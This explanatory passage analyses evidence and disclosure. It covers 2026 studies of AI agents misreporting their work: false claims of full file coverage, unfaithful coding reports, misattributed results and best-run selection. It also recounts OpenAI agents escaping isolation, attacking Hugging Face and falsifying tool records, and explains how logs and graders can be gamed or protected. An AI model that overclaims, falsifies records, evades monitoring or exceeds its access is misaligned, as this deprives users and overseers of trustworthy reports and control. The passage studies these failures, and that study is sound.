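Khan and colleagues came closer in a separate test with an AI judge. They let debaters and advocates use only arguments, only quotations, or both. Judges did worst with arguments alone, because those defending wrong answers could lie more easily, and best with quotations alone. But taking away the quotations removed both the words of the story and the guarantee that they were real. Judges might do better with quotations just because they are more specific than arguments.

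To isolate the effect of guaranteeing that quotations are real, an experiment would have to let debaters quote as much as before but leave the judge unable to tell real quotations from invented ones. Running it with and without a rival would also show whether a rival can replace the software. There is reason to doubt this, because the judge couldn't verify a debater's objection that a sentence isn't in the story, which would make it like the official's claim that a recording is fake.

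The mark also works only if the judge pays attention to it. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges sometimes believed unmarked quotations despite instructions not to. Human judges may be more careful. Of the 16 who answered a survey partway through the study, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide, but the survey didn't test how they would treat a fake quotation.

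## AI agents reporting on their own work: omission, false claims and misattributed results

The judges in the debate experiments could trust the marked quotations because software had checked them against the story. People who give work to an AI agent usually have no similar check. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by opening files, running commands and reading the results. When it finishes, it writes a *report* of what it did. The report is soft information, because the agent can write "I checked everything" whether or not it checked anything.

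The software around the agent also stores a *transcript*, the sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Users rarely follow every step, but several studies from 2026 compared agents' reports with their transcripts or with the files the agents left behind. Some reports omitted gaps in the work, some claimed work the agent hadn't done, and some attributed genuine results to the wrong experiment.

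### Claiming to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test made up of five tasks in which an agent has to review a folder of files. The tasks are to plan a software team's next round of work, vet mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review the setup of computing infrastructure, and decide whether a payments service is ready to ship. Every folder was small enough to fit in each model's working memory, and the researchers didn't break any tools or hide any files. They instructed the agent to state how it had scoped its review.

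Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. To measure coverage, a program searched the output of the agent's tools for lines that appear in only one file of the folder. A file counted as "touched" if the output included at least one such line from it, or if one of the agent's helpers, called *subagents*, had opened it. By this lenient standard, agents touched every file in only 32.1% of runs.

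An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the remaining runs by comparing what the agent delivered with the list of files it had missed. Agents admitted the gap in 13.3% of all runs, didn't mention it in 18.7%, and explicitly and falsely claimed full coverage in 35.9%.

An agent that reports a gap in its work is disclosing, and one that omits the gap is withholding. A false claim of full coverage has the effect of forging, because only an agent that touched every file could truthfully claim that. Lying this way takes less work than forging a certificate, since the agent only has to write a sentence.

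| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Falsely claimed full coverage | Highest possible share of full-coverage claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 39% |
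| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 55% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 51% |
| All runs | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% | 47% |

A user who asked about coverage can guard against omissions by treating any report that doesn't clearly state it as a sign that the agent skipped files. This policy would protect him in 54 of Grok-4.6's 62 misleading runs, but in none of Claude Opus 5's 36, because in each of those the agent claimed to have covered everything.

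He can't rely on explicit claims either. If every agent that touched all the files had said so, there would have been 775 claims of full coverage, of which 366, or 47%, were true. If some of those agents didn't say so, the true share is lower. The last column of the table gives the same upper limit for each model.

Counting touched files requires no judgment, but an AI judge sorted the other runs into three groups. The differences between models are therefore less certain in the middle columns than in the first.

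### Planted defects that agents missed

To test whether partial reviews missed more defects, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each folder, some of which an agent could find only by connecting lines from several files. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Those that skipped some files without reporting it missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that touched every file.

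Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when their tools had displayed all the relevant lines, compared with 1.8% when they hadn't. A false claim of full coverage doesn't itself cause an agent to miss a defect, but it removes the user's reason to look again. Of the 1,702 defects that agents missed across all runs, 720 were in runs with such a claim.

Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of the defects, the highest share of any group. Many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. Users of these agents were still better off than the figure suggests, because they knew the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest.

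Smyth and colleagues also tested whether dividing the work would help. In 1,200 further runs, they told six of the models either to use subagents or to do everything themselves. Using subagents raised the share of runs that touched every file. But when the review was still incomplete, between 83% and 100% of the reports, depending on the model, didn't disclose the gap. Delegation also adds a second sender, because the main agent may pass on a subagent's account without checking it. Anthropic acknowledges, in a document Smyth and colleagues quote, that its model Claude Opus 5 can pass on unchecked accounts in this way.

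These rates describe demanding reviews, not all work by AI agents. Smyth and colleagues used large folders of interconnected files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Reports from ordinary programming work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied work that real users had requested. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents, and obtained 435 usable reports. They compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it.

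The researchers call a claim *unfaithful* if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what they support. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The true share in the sample may be higher, because the researchers left some claims unresolved when evidence was missing. The share may also differ outside the sample, because the developers in SWE-chat had chosen to publish their logs and none of the code came from private company projects.

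The percentage isn't directly comparable with those from OverclaimBench, which tested only claims about coverage. Here, an agent could do everything the user asked and still write an unfaithful report by miscounting some files.

Yang and colleagues categorized a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fit more than one category, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

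| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent wrote "Done" after its changes passed 225 tests, but it had sent them to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent added four files to a list of six and reported that the total was now 14. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for silent audio without a test that isolated it. |
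| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version. |

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work and had real evidence of it. The changed code did pass the 225 tests, but that didn't show that the changes had reached the right place. In another case, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and reported "All clean". The agent had kept only the output line with the number of files checked and a note that no fixes had been applied. The line was genuine, but a later run showed that the program can print it even when it has found errors.

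Users needed an average of 4.3 further conversation turns to correct a claim. The recorded work took the agent an average of 12.7 minutes, although half of the cases took less than six.

Because this set contains only claims that a user noticed and an agent conceded, it probably leaves out errors that are hard to see. That is a concern because, in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users of AI agents judged 23 kinds of failure, and those they rated as more serious were also the ones they thought harder to notice. The researchers also found 6,623 failures described in Reddit posts, and 10.3% of these were agents misreporting what they had done. That figure measures what people complain about, so it can't be read as a failure rate.

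### Automating the comparison

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the earlier records. Its instructions draw on the categories in the table. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. FaithDetector had a *precision* (the share of its alarms that were correct) of 90.9% and a *recall* (the share of unfaithful claims it caught) of 87.0%. The baseline had a precision of 78.8% and a recall of 59.7%.

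These rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught roughly 420 of them, missed about 60 and raised about 40 false alarms. The baseline caught about 290 and raised nearly 80 false alarms. Telling the model what kinds of discrepancy to look for seems to help, but the two methods also differed in other ways, so the test didn't isolate this effect.

One false alarm concerned a claim that installing some software had created a file. The records showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the installation had succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

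The accuracy figures measure agreement with the researchers' own annotations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations may share errors with the detector. They recommend using the detector to direct a reviewer's attention and having a person make decisions such as whether software is safe to release.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Suppose the contractor's plumbing passed its inspection and his roof failed. He shows the client the plumbing certificate and says it is for the roof. If the certificate doesn't name the item inspected and the client asks the inspector whether he issued it, the inspector will truthfully say yes. The contractor has appeared to prove that his roof passed, which his true type could not have shown, without inventing a document or leaving a visible gap.

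Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that AI research agents often make this kind of error. They used material from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each tried to write follow-up papers to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 resulting papers for research integrity. Commentators tended to call such failures fabrication, and the researchers wanted to know whether that was accurate.

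The judge's own records suggested otherwise. When it checked whether a paper's description matched the agent's code, it found a mismatch 52% of the time. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320. When it checked for results that the agent had written into its code rather than computed, it found them only 1% of the time.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for their sources by hand. Of these, 158 had a proper source, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and the remaining 53 were unsupported. For 47 of the unsupported numbers, the value was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The files contained no source for the other six, though these may have been real results that the agent never saved. After adjusting for how they chose the numbers, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported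 numbers are misattributed in this way.

In one paper, the agent credited its new method with the baseline's score. In another, it reported the result of a single run as the average of three. A third paper gave a figure of 1.57, which matched only a line that recorded a step as taking 1.57 seconds.

Searching an agent's files for each number it reports catches few misattributed results, because these numbers do appear in the files. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled, between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed this check.

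The search isn't much better at catching invented results. Suppose an agent's files contain 5,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a paper reports an invented result of 0.458. Each value has a one-in-a-thousand chance of rounding to 0.458, so the chance that at least one does is above 99%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by slightly changing real numbers to make them wrong. The search still found a match for 88% of the altered numbers.

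### Checking the label as well as the number

To do better, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words attached to the same number in the files. It works in four steps.

1. It collects the numbers in the paper, along with the surrounding text or the table headings.
2. For each one, it finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the same value.
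3. It scores how well the words attached to each entry match the words in the paper, and keeps the best score.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different values. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

If C is the set of relevant words around the number in the paper and E is the set attached to the entry, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The numerator counts the words that the paper and the entry share. If the paper has five relevant words, the entry has four and they share two, there are seven different words in all, and the score is 2/√(7 × 5), or 0.34. The program certifies the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and all ten altered values score lower.

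In one paper, an agent reported an entropy (a measure of disorder) of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", gave the match a score of 0.38, and certified the reported value. In another, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in its files, but the best match was an experiment setting that scored 0.11, so the program didn't certify the result.

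Comparing words and trying altered values protect against different errors. Comparing words filters out most genuine numbers with the wrong label, but by itself it would still certify 18.9% of values constructed to be wrong. Also trying altered values cuts that to 1.3%.

When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the same evidence to an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, it recognized far more of the properly sourced numbers than the program did. But it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones, seemingly because their labels were plausible. Requiring the model and the program to agree worked best. On claims that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted had a proper source.

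### An unverified claim isn't necessarily false

The program is reliable when it certifies a number. Of the 85 numbers it certified in the labeled samples, 78 had a proper source. But it certifies only about a quarter of the results in a paper. Human annotators found a proper source for an estimated 57% of the uncertified results in one sample and 72% in the other.

A reader who assumed that every uncertified number lacked a proper source would therefore be wrong more often than right. In the first of those samples, about 66% of all results had a proper source, including 95% of certified results and 57% of uncertified ones. A missing certification is weak evidence against a result for the same reason that silence is weak evidence in Dye's model, where many silent managers had nothing to hide.

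The program misses properly sourced numbers for mundane reasons. Sometimes a sentence reports several results, so few of its words relate to each one. In other cases the files contain many similar values under similar names, or a vaguely named entry matches better than the right one.

An agent can reduce this uncertainty by keeping better records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend storing each result under a descriptive name and having software insert it into the paper, so the agent never retypes it. The program could then certify more true claims, so a failure to certify would be a better reason for suspicion. Better records raise p, the probability that a sender has evidence to show.

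Across 99 papers, the program certified an average of 76% of the numbers reported by GPT-6 Astra (based on only four papers), 63% of those reported by GPT-5.6 Sol, and 8% to 17% of those reported by each of the other seven agents. It recognized properly sourced numbers about equally well for GPT-5.6 Sol and the other agents, so the gap between them probably reflects how traceable their results were.

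Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the benchmark's AI judge but had only 14% of its numbers certified. The judge looked at just a few headline numbers in each paper, and Opus 5.5 usually reported those correctly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect its other numbers were harder to trace, though they haven't checked enough of them by hand to be sure.

The verdict also depends on the judge. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers under the same rules, it passed 12 for integrity, while the official judge had passed six. The two judges also ran on different software, which may explain part of the difference. Percentages from any single AI judge, including the one in OverclaimBench, warrant some caution.

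### Showing only the best run

An agent can also mislead with a correctly sourced and labeled number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe such a case from InnovationEval, a 2026 Epoch AI study of AI research agents. Agents trained nearly identical models many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all. After the researchers removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

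This is withholding, and it resembles the urn experiment in which a sender could draw 50 balls and show one. Results vary by chance from one training run to the next. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and its scores have a standard deviation of about one point. If an agent runs it 20 times and reports only the best score, the method will appear almost 1.9 points better on average. Every run really happened, so a checker that traced the reported score to its source would correctly certify it.

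A reader has to know how many runs there were to discount the score properly. Without the records, the reader can only suspect selection. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that a scientist who reviewed and rejected an agent's paper in another experiment wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". He may have been right, but this was one reviewer's impression.

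A reader who has the transcript can count the runs. The InnovationEval transcripts also showed that agents were aware of the practice. The other studies cannot establish as much about what led to a misleading report.

### What might lead an agent to overclaim

OverclaimBench, the SWE-chat study and the study of research papers all count a claim as an error when it doesn't match the record, so they don't show whether an agent meant to deceive. An agent that wrote "I reviewed all the files" may have lost track of what it had opened, or may have written the sentence because reviews usually include one like it. The damage is the same for a user deciding whether to rely on the report, but the cause matters more to someone trying to fix the problem.

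Smyth and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, both based on how developers train the models. Developers reward a model for outputs a grader scores highly. If the grader reads a convincing summary and doesn't check the work, the model can learn that claiming to have finished scores as well as finishing. The other possible explanation is that the training tasks were so easy that the model always did what it reported. Training then never rewarded doing the work over only claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when a real task is long and tedious.

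Rewards could produce the first outcome. For example, suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report of finished work and 0.5 for an honest admission that the work is incomplete. The grader checks the transcript in a share c of cases and gives nothing if it finds that the claim is false. An agent that stopped early can expect 1 − c points if it claims to have finished, so admitting the work is incomplete earns more only if the grader checks more than half of cases. If an admission earns 0.8 points, the grader only has to check more than 20% of cases.

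According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of the runs where they hadn't touched every file. These results don't show whether the training had an effect, because OverclaimBench didn't test o3 and its tasks, unlike the training tasks, were possible to complete.

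Punishing only false claims could push agents toward withholding, since an agent can avoid false claims by reporting almost nothing, which leaves its user knowing little. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing graders with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately, and one so cautious that it leaves out real progress. A good grader would give all three the same credit for the work but score the accurate report highest for honesty.

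Any such grader, like the studies, has to assume that the records are true. Smyth and colleagues relied on the tool outputs in the transcript, and Yang and colleagues relied on logs that developers had published. Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched result files written by the agents' programs. If an agent saved an invented score in one of those files under a suitable name and then quoted it in its paper, the researchers' program could certify the score. Similarly, an agent that could edit its transcript could add invented tool output from a file it had never opened.

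## An investigation that relied on AI agents' transcripts: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI then let three outside investigators examine the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' improvised message board, which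 held more than 70,000 messages and files.

Two parties could have affected this evidence. The agents under investigation had produced it, and OpenAI had chosen what to hand over.

### Testing the transcripts for gaps

OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That set was useful for studying the attack but unreliable for estimating how many agents had stayed out of it, because the search could miss an agent that read the board and did nothing else.

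To see how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six. It then tried about 300 attack messages and traced a quarter of them. OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of agent activity.

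Like the inspector's calendar in the house example, the board let the investigators measure the gap instead of only suspecting one.

For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search. It collected the transcripts from this test, dated 7 to 13 July, that mentioned the board's location on OpenAI's system. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators again sampled 100 messages. This time, an AI agent working for them traced 93 of the messages to the exact actions that had written them. For six more it found the likely author but not the action, and for one it found no author.

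The two numbers measure different things. Wijk and colleagues traced 99 of the 100 sampled messages to agents in the set, and concluded that those agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But the agents' transcripts had gaps. Three of the sampled messages were posted after the sending agent's transcript had ended, one about three and a half hours later. Two more came from stretches that were lost from the transcript when the agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state. The agent also lost its memory of those stretches, and later wrote that it was seeing messages it didn't remember sending. Allowing for such gaps, the investigators estimated that they had a record of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

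Finding 93 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%. The investigators also estimated the loss from resets by another method and got 3% to 4%, which is consistent with the sample. Readers can't fully check that estimate, because the initial calculation gave 7.5% and OpenAI redacted the investigators' reasons for thinking this was too high.

The test is also limited because it starts from messages on one board, so its sample can't include agents that only read the board or communicated elsewhere. The investigators found agents sharing files through outside services, but they think these channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

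### Dates and times

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day.

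That boundary is sensible for an account of the attack, but it weakened a check on the evidence. By 19 July, agents had enough control of the system hosting the message board that they could probably have edited or deleted messages. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days, so they couldn't look for such changes. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, because in the transcripts they did have, agents sometimes tried to delete messages but never seemed to succeed.

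The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the individual times with the time and computing power available. So the investigators looked for moments when an agent learned the actual time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating each one from the known times around it. Across about 139,000 attempts, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

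This test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the times near them are the easiest to estimate. The largest error was about nine hours. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and their estimates were within a few minutes of those times. The chronology is good enough to show the attack building over several days. It is weaker evidence of which of two agents acted first, especially near the beginning or end of a transcript.

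### Entries that agents had falsified

Agents had falsified tool records in at least 96 of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsification.

The number is a minimum, because the AI search that produced it missed some cases that the investigators knew about from other evidence. The finding that the tests were small and obvious is also less certain than it looks, since a search is most likely to find obvious cases. Wijk and colleagues argue that crude tests are far from falsification good enough to leave no trace. If agents had achieved the latter, some attempts of intermediate quality should have turned up too, and none did. They also saw no messages in which agents reported such a success, though they didn't look thoroughly. This is a reasonable argument against widespread falsification, but it can't exclude a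 few skillful cases.

The agents' written reasoning was somewhat reassuring. Agents openly discussed cheating in it, and a search found none planning to manipulate their reasoning to fool the automated scorer. An agent that writes down its misconduct where it doesn't expect the scorer to look is more believable than one describing its work in a final report. That would change if agents began to expect investigators to read their reasoning.

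OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no signs of redaction. The attestation is close to soft information, though any employee who knew the truth could have exposed a false statement.

OpenAI states in its own technical report, published the same day, that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the two reports cover different logs or different attempts. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so OpenAI's account is the only evidence of which logs stayed intact.

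### Two records stored in different places

The message board and the transcripts were each unreliable alone. Agents chose their own names on the board, so investigators couldn't tell from a message which run had written it or why. A transcript showed an agent's actions and reasoning, but not how many other agents were missing from the set.

Matching the board with the transcripts solved part of both problems. For example, the investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. The board held the assignments, and the transcripts showed which agents had read them and what they did next.

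Separate storage also makes an omission harder to hide. If each record lacked 5% of the messages and the losses were unrelated, only about one message in 400 would be missing from both. But an agent that could change both records could remove the same message from each, and comparing them would not expose the omission.

The comparison worked less well in the other direction. Starting from the transcripts, the investigators counted about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, compared with about 70,000 messages and files on the board. They attribute the excess mainly to messages that agents tried and failed to post, and partly to double counting. The difference isn't evidence that agents deleted messages, but the count is too rough to rule that out.

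The clearest case of cross-checking was between Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and the two companies compared their findings.

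| Item | In OpenAI's records | In Hugging Face's records |
|---|---|---|
| Login credentials | Among the files its agents had stored | Two of them already replaced in response to the break-in |
| The outside account | The agents' storage area | Appeared in its investigation |
| An OpenAI server | Used by the agents to reach the internet | Its address appeared in its investigation |

By themselves, OpenAI's files showed that its agents held credentials, but not that they had taken part in the break-in Hugging Face had reported. Hugging Face had traces of an unidentified intruder. The matching credentials made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident, and the other two matches made this much more likely. An agent that wanted to prevent the identification would have had to remove evidence from the records at both companies.

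The two sides' records also match on when the attack ended. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time. Such matches are good evidence for events that both sides recorded, but they can't reveal events that neither side recorded.

### The analysts were AI agents too

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators then checked selected passages themselves. The agents became another sender between the evidence and the reader, and their summaries were soft information even where the underlying transcript was sound.

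An investigator could check the passages an analyst quoted but not the ones it left out, as with a single advocate who has no rival. Findings that something did *not* happen were especially vulnerable to such omissions. If an analyst claims that an agent considered warning a human, a person can check the claim by reading the passage. But the finding that only three to six agents considered it, and that none went through with it, depends on the analysts having recognized every relevant passage in about 1,300 transcripts.

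The analysts made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had *overstated* how concerning it was.

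GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the incident, and could in principle have shielded the others. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of it lying but weren't confident that they would have detected one. A second reading by another developer's model would have been a useful check, since that model would be less likely to share any bias toward the agents.

Greenblatt later described the analysts' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", in a post quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Even so, the investigators say they couldn't have done a similar study in the time available without AI help. The completeness estimate also depended on AI agents, which did the tracing. A missed match would make the estimate too low, and a false match would make it too high.

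### How good was the access?

The investigators praised OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice. It gave them unredacted transcripts, let them question nine researchers in some depth, and raised the limits on their use of its models. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for the analysis. METR said the arrangement set an "excellent precedent" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

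The way the investigators obtained the larger set of transcripts fits the theory of disclosure. On 3 August they asked OpenAI for broader data, but said they could go ahead without it if they described the gap in their report. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble. It provided the rest after a draft of the report stated that the smaller set probably held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI may have just needed the extra time, but it also knew that readers would otherwise learn how much was missing.

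The terms still left OpenAI with considerable control. It set the dates, and the agreement confined the investigators to seven questions. They couldn't examine how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. In July, METR had called for investigations that would trace misbehavior to particular training runs and acknowledged that these might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

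OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. With that statement, readers can at least see where the important gaps are.

Another weakness is that the investigators depended on OpenAI's voluntary invitation. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. A receiver who needs the sender's permission to look risks losing access by being as skeptical as Grossman's buyer, who loses nothing by assuming the worst.

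The dispute continued in November, when OpenAI announced further assessments by METR and three other organizations. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could approve the assessors' team members in many cases and choose which staff they spoke to, which fell short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes a useful protection in the terms for one assessor, Apollo Research. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers will then know that something is missing, but must still judge whether OpenAI is protecting a trade secret or hiding bad news.

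## Records that an AI agent cannot write for itself

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds. The agent asks a payment company to send the money, then records each refund in a log. One morning it refunds $40, $250 and $60, although the shop's rules cap refunds at $100. If the log is an ordinary file, the agent could change $250 to $25, delete the entry, or invent and backdate a manager's approval. The shop would be in a worse position than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who had a second record to compare with the transcripts.

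Cryptographic tools, most of them decades old, can stop some of these changes and expose others, but no single tool handles all of them.

### Signatures

A *digital signature* depends on a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. She uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits that exact message. If someone changes $250 to $25 in the message, the check fails, and nobody knows a practical way to compute a valid signature for the changed message without the private key.

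A valid signature is hard evidence that someone with the private key signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. If the agent holds the key, it can sign "refunded $25" as easily as "refunded $250", so the signed statement is still soft information about the refund.

If the payment company holds the key and signs a receipt for each refund, the agent's evidence set M(t) shrinks, where t is the true list of refunds. Without signatures, M(t) contains every list of refunds the agent could type. If the shop accepts only signed receipts, M(t) contains only selections from the receipts that the company issued. With three receipts, there are eight selections, from none to all three. The agent can no longer forge receipts, but it can still withhold genuine ones.

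Signatures also don't establish when something happened, because a signer can write any date she likes.

### Linking the entries

A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint under SHA-256, a common hash function. In a *hash chain*, each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it, and its own fingerprint is computed from both its content and that stored value.

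Real fingerprints are too long to work out by hand, so this toy version uses three digits. Each fingerprint is the last three digits of 37 times the previous entry's fingerprint plus 91 times the refund in dollars. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint. The table shows the fingerprints for the shop's three refunds, before and after the agent changes the second from $250 to $25.

| Version of the log | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Fingerprint of entry 2 stored in entry 3 | Entry 3 |
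|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 640 | 430 | 430 | 370 |
| Entry 2 edited | 640 | 955 | 430 | 370 |
| Entry 2 edited and entry 3 recalculated | 640 | 955 | 955 | 795 |

In the second row, anyone who checks the log will calculate 955 for entry 2 and find 430 in entry 3. The agent can make the log consistent again by recalculating entry 3, as in the last row. But the final fingerprint is now 795, so a shop that had saved the number 370 somewhere else would notice. A chain therefore lets the shop protect a log of any length by keeping one short number where the agent can't change it.

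If the shop hasn't saved that number, the agent can also edit or delete the last entry without detection, because no later entry refers to it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner found this problem when they tested a system for logging AI agents' actions (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026). They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated events. A simple chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry.

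An intruder who takes over the logging machine may also find the keys that protect the log. Schneier and Kelsey described a method that needs little computation and stops the intruder from changing or destroying entries written before the takeover without detection, in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee had named this goal *forward integrity* in 1997.

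A common method is to replace the key after every entry. The machine starts with a secret key, and the owner keeps a copy elsewhere. The machine uses the key to calculate a check value for the first entry, puts the key through a hash function to get the next key, and erases the old one. The owner can recompute every key from her copy. An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only the key for entry 1,001, and he can't run the hash function backwards to recover earlier keys.

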